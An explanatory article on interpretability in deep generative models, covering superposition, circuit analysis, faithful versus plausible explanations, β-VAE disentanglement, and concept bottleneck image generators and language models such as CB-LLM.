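# Explainable generative AI architectures: interpretability, performance and faithfulness in deep networks

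## Why deep generative models are hard to interpret

A generative model produces new data resembling the data it learned from. The best known are large language models, which write text, and image generators, which turn written descriptions into pictures. Nearly all generative models are deep neural networks, which are long sequences of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers choose how to arrange the operations, but an automatic training procedure sets the weights. A person can therefore inspect every weight and every operation and still not know why a model wrote a particular sentence. Interpretability researchers look for explanations of these computations that people can understand and check.

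### How a generative model produces output

A language model continuing the words "The secretaries near the cars" should choose "have" rather than "has", because the subject, "secretaries", is plural. This example comes from a standard test of subject-verb agreement. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the test in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* to trace what happens inside a model.

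The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so that the list at "cars" can reflect that the subject was plural. The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and pass it through a simple nonlinear function. One common function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

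Both parts add their output to the list they received. If r is the list at one position, a the attention output and m the MLP output, then layer i computes

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i).

A position's hidden state after a given layer is a list of numbers, the sum of the position's embedding and everything the layers so far have added.

After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token y in its vocabulary. It multiplies the final hidden state h entry by entry with a stored list of weights W_y for that token and adds up the products: ℓ_y = h · W_y. To turn the logits into probabilities, it raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next token. Models that write from left to right in this way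 are called autoregressive.

Diffusion models use a different generation procedure. An image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps until a picture remains. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for text that uses masks instead of noise. During training, each token is masked with probability t, where t varies between 0 and 1, and the model has to restore the masked tokens. To generate text, the model starts from a fully masked passage and fills it in over several rounds. It still computes hidden states and logits, and the difficulties below apply to it as well.

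### Training asks only for good predictions

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of error. For an autoregressive model and a text of N tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The formula has no term for readable parts. Two sets of weights with the same loss count as equally good, even if a person could follow one and not the other.

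Madsen and colleagues argue that deep generative models are hard to interpret mainly because training doesn't require them to be interpretable. Without such a requirement, nothing makes a hidden state break up into meaningful units or a model's written reasoning match its internal computation. They work at Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, so the diagnosis favours their own product. Readable structure can still appear as a by-product of training. Image classifiers contain neurons that reliably detect curves, and Arora and colleagues found the neurons of a language model more usable for explanation than most researchers had assumed. But the loss doesn't ensure that such structure will appear, or that it will cover the behaviour someone needs to understand.

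### Superposition

Deep networks are hard to interpret one neuron at a time because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Other neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as a dog's snout or a mention of a city, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

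Elhage and colleagues explored one explanation. Suppose a network represents each feature (a recognisable property of the input) as a direction in the space of hidden states. If feature i has strength fᵢ and direction wᵢ, the hidden state is the sum h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, and the product wᵢ · h gives a reading of feature i. When all the directions are at right angles, every reading is exact. But a space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles, and there are far more features worth tracking than a layer has dimensions. The network can represent more features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

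*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example small enough to compute by hand. Three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, represent the features A, B and C. The dot product of any two different arrows is −0.5. A ReLU sets negative readings to zero.

| Active features (strength 1) | Readings of A, B, C before the cut-off | After the cut-off |
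|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only feature A is active, the overlap produces false readings of −0.5 for B and C, but the cut-off removes them. Two dimensions can therefore hold three features without error as long as only one is active at a time. When A and B are both active, each lowers the other's reading from 1 to 0.5. When all three are active at equal strength, their arrows cancel and the hidden state is zero, the same as when none is active, so no method could recover them.

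The arrangement is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If each of the three is active one time in a hundred, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about 0.03 per cent of inputs. In a simpler case, only one dimension is available for two features, each independently on with probability p and otherwise off. Keeping one feature and always reading the other as absent gives an expected squared error of p. Storing them as opposites, +1 and −1, causes errors only when both are on, which gives an expected squared error of 2p². Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half.

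Such arrangements arise in training without being built in. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions and recover them. When the features were almost always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, because it could not filter out the interference between them. Spaces with many dimensions have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

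It is less certain how much of this carries over to large models. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what to generalise to real networks. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) analysed four families of open language models and concluded that all of them show strong superposition, with losses that follow the pattern predicted by the paper's own toy model. Shi and colleagues point out that this analysis treated tokens as the features and measured only the final step, where hidden states become logits. Polysemantic neurons can also have causes other than superposition. For example, if two features are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both features even though they don't overlap. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

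The meaningful units in a deep network may not be its neurons, and there may be more of these units than neurons. The directions that represent them are also unknown, so researchers have to estimate them, for instance with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that express each hidden state as a combination of a few features.

### Many layers and many solutions

Even a complete list of features would not show how the model uses them. To give "have" a higher probability than "has", the model has to identify the subject, ignore the nearer noun "cars" and carry information about the subject to the last position. Each part adds its output to a running sum, so an early part can influence the logits both directly and through any combination of later parts. In a model with 32 layers, and so 64 parts, there are 2⁶⁴ routes from an embedding to the output at a single position, counting each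 part as either used or bypassed. Most of these routes may have almost no effect, but an explanation has to identify the ones that matter.

Different networks can also perform the same task through different internal workings. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that changing the random starting weights or the order of the training data typically produces a different network with almost identical performance. This is called the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) credits the statistician Leo Breiman with bringing the term into modelling in 2001, for sets of good models with similar error rates.

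Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) provide an example in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained small networks to add numbers as on a clock face with 59 hours instead of 12. The networks they examined most closely placed the numbers around a circle. One, with ordinary attention, added the two numbers' angles, as a clock hand moves from ten o'clock to one o'clock in three hours. Another, with its attention held constant, took the midpoint between the two numbers. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the line identifies the sum. Zhong and colleagues called this the pizza method because the regions around the lines look like slices.

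A weakness in the midpoint method makes it possible to tell the two methods apart. On a 12-hour circle, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums differ. A network that uses midpoints should therefore answer with lower confidence when the two numbers are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues saw this in the network with constant attention. When they reduced its embeddings to a single circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in its logits, and the clock formula for about 75 per cent.

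The two networks differ in their individual operations, but McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both carry out the same more abstract procedure. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one that all the sets share. Two programs can similarly use the same search strategy with different data structures. If the paper is right, an explanation of the abstract procedure would hold for both networks, while an explanation of the individual operations would hold only for the network it came from.

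A single network can also have many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They checked every possible circuit (subset of connected parts) and found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly on their own. Each had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer explanations, and larger networks had more. These exhaustive counts come only from toy networks, because nobody can enumerate the circuits of a large one. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge the pragmatic view that if an explanation lets people predict and control the model, it may not matter that other explanations would too.

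### Plausible and faithful explanations

Researchers need a way to judge the many candidate explanations of a model's output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two standards that researchers often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. A system that learns from human-written explanations may produce very plausible ones with no guarantee that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

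An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlighting doesn't show which words the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against asking people to rate faithfulness, because anyone who could do so would already understand the model. They expect perfect faithfulness to be unattainable, since an explanation simplifies what it explains, and propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

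Many published tests of explanations rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The Rashomon effect, in which different models reach similar accuracy on the same data, is a good reason to doubt this. A method that gives different explanations for two equally accurate models may be describing a real difference between them.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) call a model's interpretability intrinsic when its readable parts lie on the path by which it computes its output, so that changing those parts directly changes the output. Post hoc explanation applies separate tools to an already trained model. Some designs combine readable parts with a side channel that carries whatever those parts leave out, and Gao and colleagues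 classify these designs as intrinsic but only partly transparent. Having readable parts on the path doesn't by itself make an explanation faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a claim of inherent interpretability should be tested like any other, and note that researchers had made this claim about attention weights before later studies cast doubt on it.

### Testing an explanation by intervention

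The basic test of an explanation's faithfulness is to use it to predict the effect of a change inside the model, then make the change and compare the result with the prediction. Suppose that, according to an explanation, a part of the hidden state that represents a plural subject adds 1.5 to the logit for "have". Removing that part should then lower the logit by 1.5. If the researcher removes it and runs the model again, a drop of 1.4 would support the explanation, and a drop of 0.1 would count heavily against it. Madsen and colleagues write the condition as |Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ, where Δℓ is the observed change in the logit, Δ̂ℓ is the predicted change and ξ is the largest acceptable error.

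Arora and colleagues apply the same idea to whole circuits. They measure how strongly the model prefers the right verb form, as the difference between the two logits. Then they replace everything outside the circuit with its average value over many inputs and measure again. With m for this difference, the score is

(m(circuit alone) − m(everything replaced)) / (m(full model) − m(everything replaced)).

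A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's full preference. Researchers also run the reverse test, replacing the circuit and keeping the rest of the model. The score should then fall to 0. If it doesn't, the circuit has left out parts of the model that can do the same job.

Ablation means removing or replacing part of a network, and the result depends on the replacement chosen. Setting a neuron to zero may put the network into a state that never occurred in training, in which case the output shows the model's response to an unfamiliar state rather than the neuron's normal contribution. Madsen and colleagues therefore require that the changed states be of a kind that occurred in training. For example, a model trained to fill in masked words already has a way to represent a missing word.

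A part of a model can also pass an intervention test when its label is wrong. A variable labelled "sports" might carry information about gender as well, and its effect on the output could still match the prediction exactly. For reasons like this, Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature. The weakest is that the hidden state contains some information about the feature. Stronger claims are that researchers can read its value accurately, that they have found its true direction, that the model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the hidden state, and that changing the feature changes behaviour by the route claimed. The strongest is that the explanation correctly predicts the results of changes that were not used to construct it.

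### Measuring performance

To find out how much interpretability reduces a model's performance, researchers need a way to measure performance. One measure is the loss on text that the model did not see in training, where lower is better. The loss is expressed in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A loss of 2 nats means that the model gave the correct tokens a probability of about 13.5 per cent on average (the geometric mean), and a reduction of 0.1 nats multiplies that probability by about 1.1. Because masked diffusion models restore hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one, their raw losses are not directly comparable with those of autoregressive models.

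Benchmarks, the other common measure, are fixed sets of problems in areas such as mathematics, programming or general knowledge. A model's result is usually the percentage it solves, often averaged over several sets. Benchmarks are closer than loss to what users care about, but small differences in loss can be hard to see in them, and scores depend on which subjects the training data covered. For either measure, a fair comparison needs models trained with similar amounts of data and computing power. Otherwise, a gap may be due to differences in data or computing power rather than the interpretable design.

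### Where researchers disagree

Older models that people could read directly, such as linear regression, were too limited for language, which is why many people believe that making a model interpretable must reduce its performance. Researchers who reject that belief try to build readable parts into modern networks. Some design image generators in which separate variables control separate properties of the picture. Others build language models that make predictions through named concepts, keep only a few connections, or divide the work among many small expert networks. Other researchers leave the design alone, train the most capable model they can, and either explain it afterwards or read the reasoning it writes before its answer. A third group doubts that large models can be explained completely and aims for partial explanations that are good enough for a particular purpose.

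Researchers disagree about whether interpretability lowers performance, and whether any loss grows as models get larger. They also disagree about whether explanations, either built into the model or made afterwards, are faithful to the computation that produced the output.

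## The case for image generators with separable latent factors

Some researchers want an image generator to work from a few variables that each control one visible property of the picture. In a face generator, one variable might set the direction of the head and another the hairstyle. A person could read the values to see what the model would draw, and change one property by changing one value. Researchers call these variables latent, because they don't appear in the training data, and call the visible properties factors of variation. A representation is disentangled if each latent variable responds to one factor and hardly at all to the others.

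Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, saw a further advantage in being able to recombine factors. A model that stores size and colour separately could learn from small green apples and big red ones and then draw a big green one. One of their models drew an armchair on the round base of an office chair, although its training images contained no such chair.

### The variational autoencoder

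Higgins and colleagues started from the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which consists of two networks. An encoder turns an image x into a short list of latent variables z, and a decoder turns the list back into an image. For each latent variable the encoder gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ instead of an exact value. The training software then draws

z = μ + σε,

where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The decoder has to reconstruct the image from these noisy values. To generate a new image, the software skips the encoder, draws every latent variable from a standard normal distribution and runs the decoder.

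This only works if the encoder's values during training resemble draws from a standard normal distribution. The training objective therefore has one term for accurate reconstruction and another for staying close to that distribution. Higgins and colleagues gave the second term an adjustable weight, β:

L = E[log p(x|z)] − β · D(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

Training makes L as large as possible. The first term is the average log probability that the decoder gives to the original image. In the second, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the encoder's distribution for this image, q(z|x), lies from the standard normal distribution, p(z). For a single latent variable it equals

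D = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

D is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1. If that holds for every image, the latent variable is pure noise and gives the decoder no information about the image. For the latent variable to carry information, the encoder has to move μ away from 0 for some images or make σ smaller, and either change increases D.

Suppose the encoder records the size of an object with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, so D is about 3.8 nats. If recording the size this precisely improves the reconstruction term by 10, the gain exceeds the penalty when β is 1. When β is 4, the penalty is about 15.2, so the model does better if it records the size less precisely or omits it.

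When β is 1, the model is an ordinary VAE, and L is a lower bound on the log probability that the model gives to the image, so training works directly towards good predictions. A larger β restricts the latent variables more but reduces some of that performance. β therefore controls the trade-off between interpretability and performance.

### Why a higher β separates factors and blurs images

Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, proposed an explanation for why the restriction separates factors. Each latent variable has its own noise level, and the more a property matters for reconstruction, the less noise it should get. The model can only give two properties different noise levels if it stores them in different latent variables, so limited capacity favours storing them separately.

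"Understanding disentangling in β-VAE" describes an experiment in which a model received the true factors behind simple pictures of white shapes on a black background. The experiment slowly raised the amount of information the model could pass on, from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats, the model used only position and drew blurred blobs in the right places. At 7.3 nats it also reproduced size, at 15.4 the kind of shape, and at 23.8 rotation. Position came first because the training objective compares images pixel by pixel, and a shape drawn a few pixels out of place matches badly.

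The same experiment shows why reconstructions blur. When the penalty on information is high, the model first drops the details that change few pixels, whether or not they matter to a viewer. Higgins and colleagues reported that a high β made reconstructions blurrier and caused the model to lose some factors that make only a small difference in pixels.

To measure separation, Higgins and colleagues built a dataset of 737,280 images of hearts, ovals and squares, covering every combination of shape, horizontal and vertical position, size and rotation. They took pairs of images that shared one factor and differed at random in the others, then trained a simple linear classifier to identify the shared factor from the average differences between the pairs' latent variables. It was right 99.23 per cent of the time with β at 4, and 61.58 per cent with an ordinary VAE. Principal component analysis,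 a linear method, reached 84.9 per cent, so a high score on this test doesn't require a deep network. Raising β improved separation until the latent variables could no longer carry all the factors, at which point the model mixed them again.

Later researchers tried to separate the factors without blurring the images. Burgess and colleagues replaced the fixed weight with a divergence target that rises during training, so the model learns the most important factors first and adds detail later. They reported good separation without the earlier loss of reconstruction accuracy. But *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) describes such hand-designed schedules as hard to control across datasets, and combines a β-VAE with a diffusion model instead.

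### Why data alone cannot identify the factors

Burgess and colleagues' explanation depends on some factors mattering more than others, so it doesn't show why horizontal and vertical position, which matter equally, would end up in separate variables. Higgins and colleagues found that latent variables very often lined up with the factors a person would choose, but acknowledged that nothing guaranteed this.

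Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee separable latent factors from images alone. They showed that the latent variables of any generator with two or more independent ones can be transformed in infinitely many ways that make every new variable depend on every old one but keep the variables' overall distribution the same.

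The idea is easiest to see with two latent variables, a for size and b for brightness, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. On a graph, many draws form a round cloud centred on zero. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

Rotating a round cloud of points doesn't change its shape, so u and v are also independent and standard normal. A second decoder can undo the rotation and then apply the original decoder, so it produces the same images with the same probabilities. But its variables no longer have simple meanings. For example, if v stays at 0 and u rises from 0 to 1.41, size and brightness both rise from 0 to 1.

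For variables with other distributions, the proof first converts each variable to a standard normal one by matching percentiles, so that a value higher than 84 per cent of draws becomes roughly 1. It then applies the rotation and converts the results back. In more than two dimensions, Locatello and colleagues used transformations that give every old variable some weight in every new one.

A learning method trained only on images can't distinguish the two generators, so whatever representation it learns will be entangled relative to at least one of them. This is an extreme case of the Rashomon effect, since the two generators have identical performance and differ only in whether a person can interpret them.

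The theorem still allows that real images may have structure a method can exploit, if its built-in assumptions happen to suit them. To find out whether existing methods did this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using β-VAE and five related methods on seven datasets. They tried six strengths of each method's extra penalty and repeated every setting with 50 random starting points.

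On average, the choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variation in separation scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random starting point accounted for the rest. With a lucky starting point, a run with a poor setting often scored higher than an unlucky run with a good setting.

Locatello and colleagues also found that reconstruction error and the other measures available without labels didn't reliably identify the good runs. When the measure of separation stayed the same, settings that had worked well on one dataset matched or beat a randomly chosen model on another dataset 59.3 per cent of the time. Higgins and colleagues had suggested choosing β with a small set of labels or by looking at the images, but both methods use human knowledge of the factors.

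Locatello and colleagues fixed the penalty strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better with other values, and they used mostly toy-like datasets. They found no reliable sign that better-separated representations let later models learn from fewer examples, though they did not test whether people found these representations easier to interpret. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the measures of separation don't always agree.

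Locatello and colleagues recommended that researchers state their assumptions and use extra information, such as groups of related images or the order of frames in a video. Some researchers continued to work on separating factors without labels, while others gave the model labels for the properties people cared about.

### Concept bottleneck generative models

Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, cited the impossibility result as a reason to train with labels. They adapted a design in which an image classifier first predicts named concepts and then uses them to choose a category. But no list of concepts covers everything a generator has to put in a picture. Labels such as "smiling" and "wavy hair" leave out the background and the exact shape of the nose, so the researchers added an unlabelled channel for everything else.

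For each concept, the model computes two lists of numbers from its hidden state, w⁺ for the concept being present and w⁻ for its being absent. It also predicts a probability c that the concept is present, and mixes the two lists accordingly:

w = c·w⁺ + (1 − c)·w⁻.

The rest of the generator receives the mixed lists for all the concepts, along with the unlabelled channel. A user steers the model by replacing c with a chosen value. For example, setting c to 1 for "smiling" passes on only the "present" list.

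The training loss has three parts:

total loss = generation loss + α · concept loss + λ · overlap penalty.

The generation loss is the usual one for the type of model, and the concept loss penalises wrong predictions of the labels. The overlap penalty is the average absolute cosine similarity between each concept's list and the unlabelled channel, so it is zero when every list is at right angles to the channel. Without this penalty, the unlabelled channel could repeat what the concepts encode, and changing a concept would have less effect. The penalty reduces this risk but does not remove it, and Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that concepts can still show leakage, meaning they carry information beyond their labels.

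Ismail and colleagues tried the layer in three types of generator. In VAEs, they made it the first layer of the decoder. In generative adversarial networks (GANs), where a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, they placed it at the generator's input. In diffusion models, they put it after the middle block of the U-Net, a network that shrinks an image and then enlarges it again. U-Nets normally have connections that bypass the middle block, so some image information can reach the output without passing through the concepts.

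To test steering, the researchers generated 1,000 images in which a separate classifier did not detect a concept, then switched the concept on. The success rate is the percentage of new images in which the classifier detected it. They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images as represented by an image-recognition network. A lower FID is better. The table gives results on photographs of celebrities, with the steering success rate averaged over eight concepts. The FID scores for GANs come from StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN design.

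| Generator | Steering success, best conventional method | Steering success, concept layer | FID, ordinary model | FID, concept layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 9.2% | 25.6% | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Diffusion | 7.2% | 13.8% | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| VAE | 5.9% | 16.3% | 8.4 | 8.2 |

The concept layer made almost no difference to image quality. Adding it to StyleGAN2 changed the FID on photographs of birds from 16.4 to 16.7. But when Ismail and colleagues removed the unlabelled channel from a GAN, its FID rose to 44.1. Image quality therefore depended heavily on that channel, so the small FID differences don't show that named concepts alone can produce good pictures.

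Steering worked better than with conventional methods but still failed most of the time. Success also varied widely between concepts. The concept-layer GAN succeeded 53.7 per cent of the time for "male" but only 8.2 per cent for "mouth open", where a conventional method did better. Its advantage was clearest with many concepts. When the number of concepts rose from eight to 40, its success rate fell only to 23.1 per cent, while that of the best conventional GAN in the earlier comparison fell from 9.2 to 1.2 per cent.

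Ismail and colleagues also checked by eye whether images matched the concepts they had set. In 50 samples per model, they found a match 87 per cent of the time for a VAE trained on faces and 96 per cent for a diffusion model trained on coloured digits. The face check used "male" and "smiling", although steering the VAE towards these concepts had succeeded only 14.3 and 19.4 per cent of the time. Part of the gap may arise because the steering test used only images that initially lacked the concept, whereas the visual check used random samples. The steering test is harder and used far more images.

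The layer can also expose faults in the training data. Ismail and colleagues swapped the labels for two painters, Thomas Kinkade and Vincent van Gogh, and added pictures of full cups labelled "empty". When prompted for an empty cup in Kinkade's style, the model drew a full cup in van Gogh's. The concept probabilities pointed to the faulty labels, which the researchers could then check in the data. The main practical drawback is the need for labels, although in one test steering the GAN worked as well with about 20 per cent of the images labelled as with all of them labelled.

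### Adding concepts to trained generators and diffusion models

Training a large generator from scratch is expensive. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (Kulkarni et al., 2025) instead adds a concept bottleneck to a trained generator and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. The bottleneck translates the generator's hidden state into concepts and back.

Kulkarni and colleagues' other method, the concept controller, avoids this translation. *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) describes the controller as steering by small, calculated changes to the hidden state until that state reflects the desired concepts. Since the concept predictor isn't on the path to the image, the method is closer to after-the-fact explanation than to built-in interpretability.

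*CoCo-Bot* (2025) instead sends all the information through explicit concepts. With a StyleGAN2 pretrained on celebrity faces, the method improved control over concepts and kept what the paper calls "competitive visual quality". If this quality holds up in direct FID comparisons, an unlabelled channel may be less necessary than Ismail and colleagues' result suggests.

Diffusion models present another difficulty because they build an image over many steps. *Concept Bottleneck Diffusion for Steerable Generation* argues that a bottleneck inside the network suits generators that work in one step, such as GANs, better than diffusion models. Its method, CBDiffuse, instead puts the concepts in the compressed representation that the model denoises, so they are present throughout generation. CBDiffuse steered images of faces and birds better than earlier methods did.

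*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) keeps the bottleneck inside the network, in place of the U-Net's middle block. The model can infer concepts from a noisy image or take them from a user. It generates counterfactual images, which show how a picture would look with a particular concept changed and are meant to help people understand another model's decisions.

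Ismail and colleagues tested their design only on images and warned that it was less clear what the concepts should be for text. Two of them, Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and Julius Adebayo, later worked on the language models that Madsen and colleagues built around named concepts.

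## The case for language models that predict through named concepts

An image generator for faces can work with a short list of labels such as "smiling" and "wavy hair". A language model can write about anything, so its list of named concepts has to be far longer, and someone has to label a huge amount of text to train it. Some researchers think this extra work is worthwhile because they don't trust explanations that people add to a model after training.

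### The argument for building explanations in

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gave the best-known version of the argument in a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin argued that when a simpler model serves as the explanation of a complicated one, the explanation must be wrong for some inputs, because otherwise people could use it and discard the complicated model. For decisions in medicine or criminal justice, Rudin therefore recommended models whose workings people can read. Rudin also argued that such models need not be less accurate, but mainly for tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of past convictions, which text lacks.

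Adebayo (2024), the chief executive of Guide Labs, similarly argues in *Interpretable Intelligence* that reverse engineering current AI systems has produced "plausible-looking explanations" but no systems that people can reliably steer and understand.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states, for instance to tell whether a passage is about sport. High accuracy shows that the hidden states contain this information, but the model may not use it to choose the next word. An explanation that attributes the word to the topic of sport would then be false. Madsen and colleagues conclude that an explanation is secure only if the variables it mentions are used to compute the output. If a model computes its logits partly from a sports variable, the contribution reported in the explanation is one of the numbers added to produce those logits.

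Taking part in the computation is not enough by itself, so Madsen and colleagues set five conditions for calling a model inherently interpretable:

- Nativeness: the explained variables are part of the computation that produces the output.
- Agreement: the explanation predicts, within a stated error, how the output changes when someone changes a variable.
- Validity: those changes put the model into states of a kind that training covered.
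- Interpretation: the description of each variable correctly says what the variable encodes.
- Coverage: the explained variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

A suitable formula can guarantee nativeness, and it can guarantee agreement for changes made at the last step before the logits. The other conditions depend on the training data and objective, which is why Madsen and colleagues want to build interpretability in from the start.

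Language models that predict through named concepts also partly address the Rashomon effect, in which many different models perform equally well. An after-the-fact explanation describes whichever of these models training happened to produce. If the designers fix the list of concepts and the formula for their contributions before training, people can read every resulting model in the same terms, although two training runs could still give the concepts different contributions for the same sentence.

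Madsen and colleagues limit the term "inherently interpretable" to particular questions about an output. They don't claim that people can understand every neuron or attention component. In their model, dozens of ordinary layers come before the readable one.

### Concept bottlenecks and word senses

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. One of their models graded arthritis in knee X-rays. It first estimated features that a doctor would look for, such as bone spurs, and then computed the grade from those estimates alone. A doctor who disagreed about a bone spur could correct the estimate and see how the grade changed. Each training image had to be labeled with both the concepts and the final answer.

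This strict bottleneck often reduced accuracy, as Gao and colleagues note, so later designs added an unlabelled side channel like the one in the image generators.

Backpack language models, which John Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoid the need for labels. Each word in the vocabulary has several sense vectors, which are lists of numbers that capture different aspects of its meaning and stay the same in every context. To predict the next word, the model adds up the sense vectors of the words so far:

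h = Σ αᵢvᵢ,

where vᵢ is a sense vector and αᵢ is a weight that is never negative. The result h then determines the logits. For "bank", the model might give a large weight to a vector related to money in one sentence and to a vector related to rivers in another. A person can find out what a sense vector does by looking at the words whose logits it raises. The weights depend on the whole text and come from an ordinary network, so the explanation shows which senses the model added up but not why it chose those weights.

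### CB-LLM

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, applied named concepts and a side channel to text generation. Their method, CB-LLM, replaces the output stage of a trained language model, in this case a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights.

The final hidden state feeds two layers side by side. One is the concept layer, which has one neuron for each named concept, with a ReLU so that its activation can't be negative. The other has unlabelled neurons for everything else that the next word depends on, such as grammar. A linear layer turns both sets of activations into logits. Each concept neuron therefore adds its activation, multiplied by a fixed weight, to the logit of each token.

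Sun and colleagues trained the system to predict both the next token and the right concept. As in the image generators, the unlabelled neurons can encode the same information as the concept neurons, which leaves the concept neurons with little effect on the output.

To prevent this, the researchers used adversarial training, in which two parts of a system have opposing aims. A linear classifier tries to guess the concept from the unlabelled neurons. The unlabelled layer learns to make the classifier give every concept the same probability. Its loss is

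Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the classifier's probability for concept k. With four concepts, this is 0 when the classifier is certain and about −1.39 when it gives each concept 25 per cent. Lowering the loss therefore removes clues about the concept from the unlabelled neurons. After training, the researchers discard the classifier.

They tested the design on four public datasets and used the datasets' own categories as concepts. For news articles, the concepts were world, sport, business and technology. To steer the model, they set one concept neuron to 100 and the others to 0, then had it generate 100 tokens without a prompt. They used a separate classifier to check whether the text matched the chosen concept. The table compares the success rates with the rate expected if the setting had no effect.

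| Dataset | Concepts | No effect | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 2 | 50% | 57% | 82% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 2 | 50% | 69% | 95% |
| News (AG News) | 4 | 25% | 52% | 85% |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) | 14 | 7% | 21% | 76% |

The concept neurons detected the right concept almost equally often with and without adversarial training, and more than 99 per cent of the time in both cases on the encyclopedia entries. But adversarial training made the output depend much more on these neurons. A neuron can therefore lie on the path to the output and detect its concept very well, yet have only a weak influence on what the model writes.

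Sun and colleagues also built a chatbot with four concept neurons. Two detect whether a user's request is benign or harmful, and two control whether the reply is benign or toxic. Setting the reply neurons had the intended effect in about 91 per cent of tests. Setting them can also make the chatbot more toxic, so its safety depends on who can change the settings.

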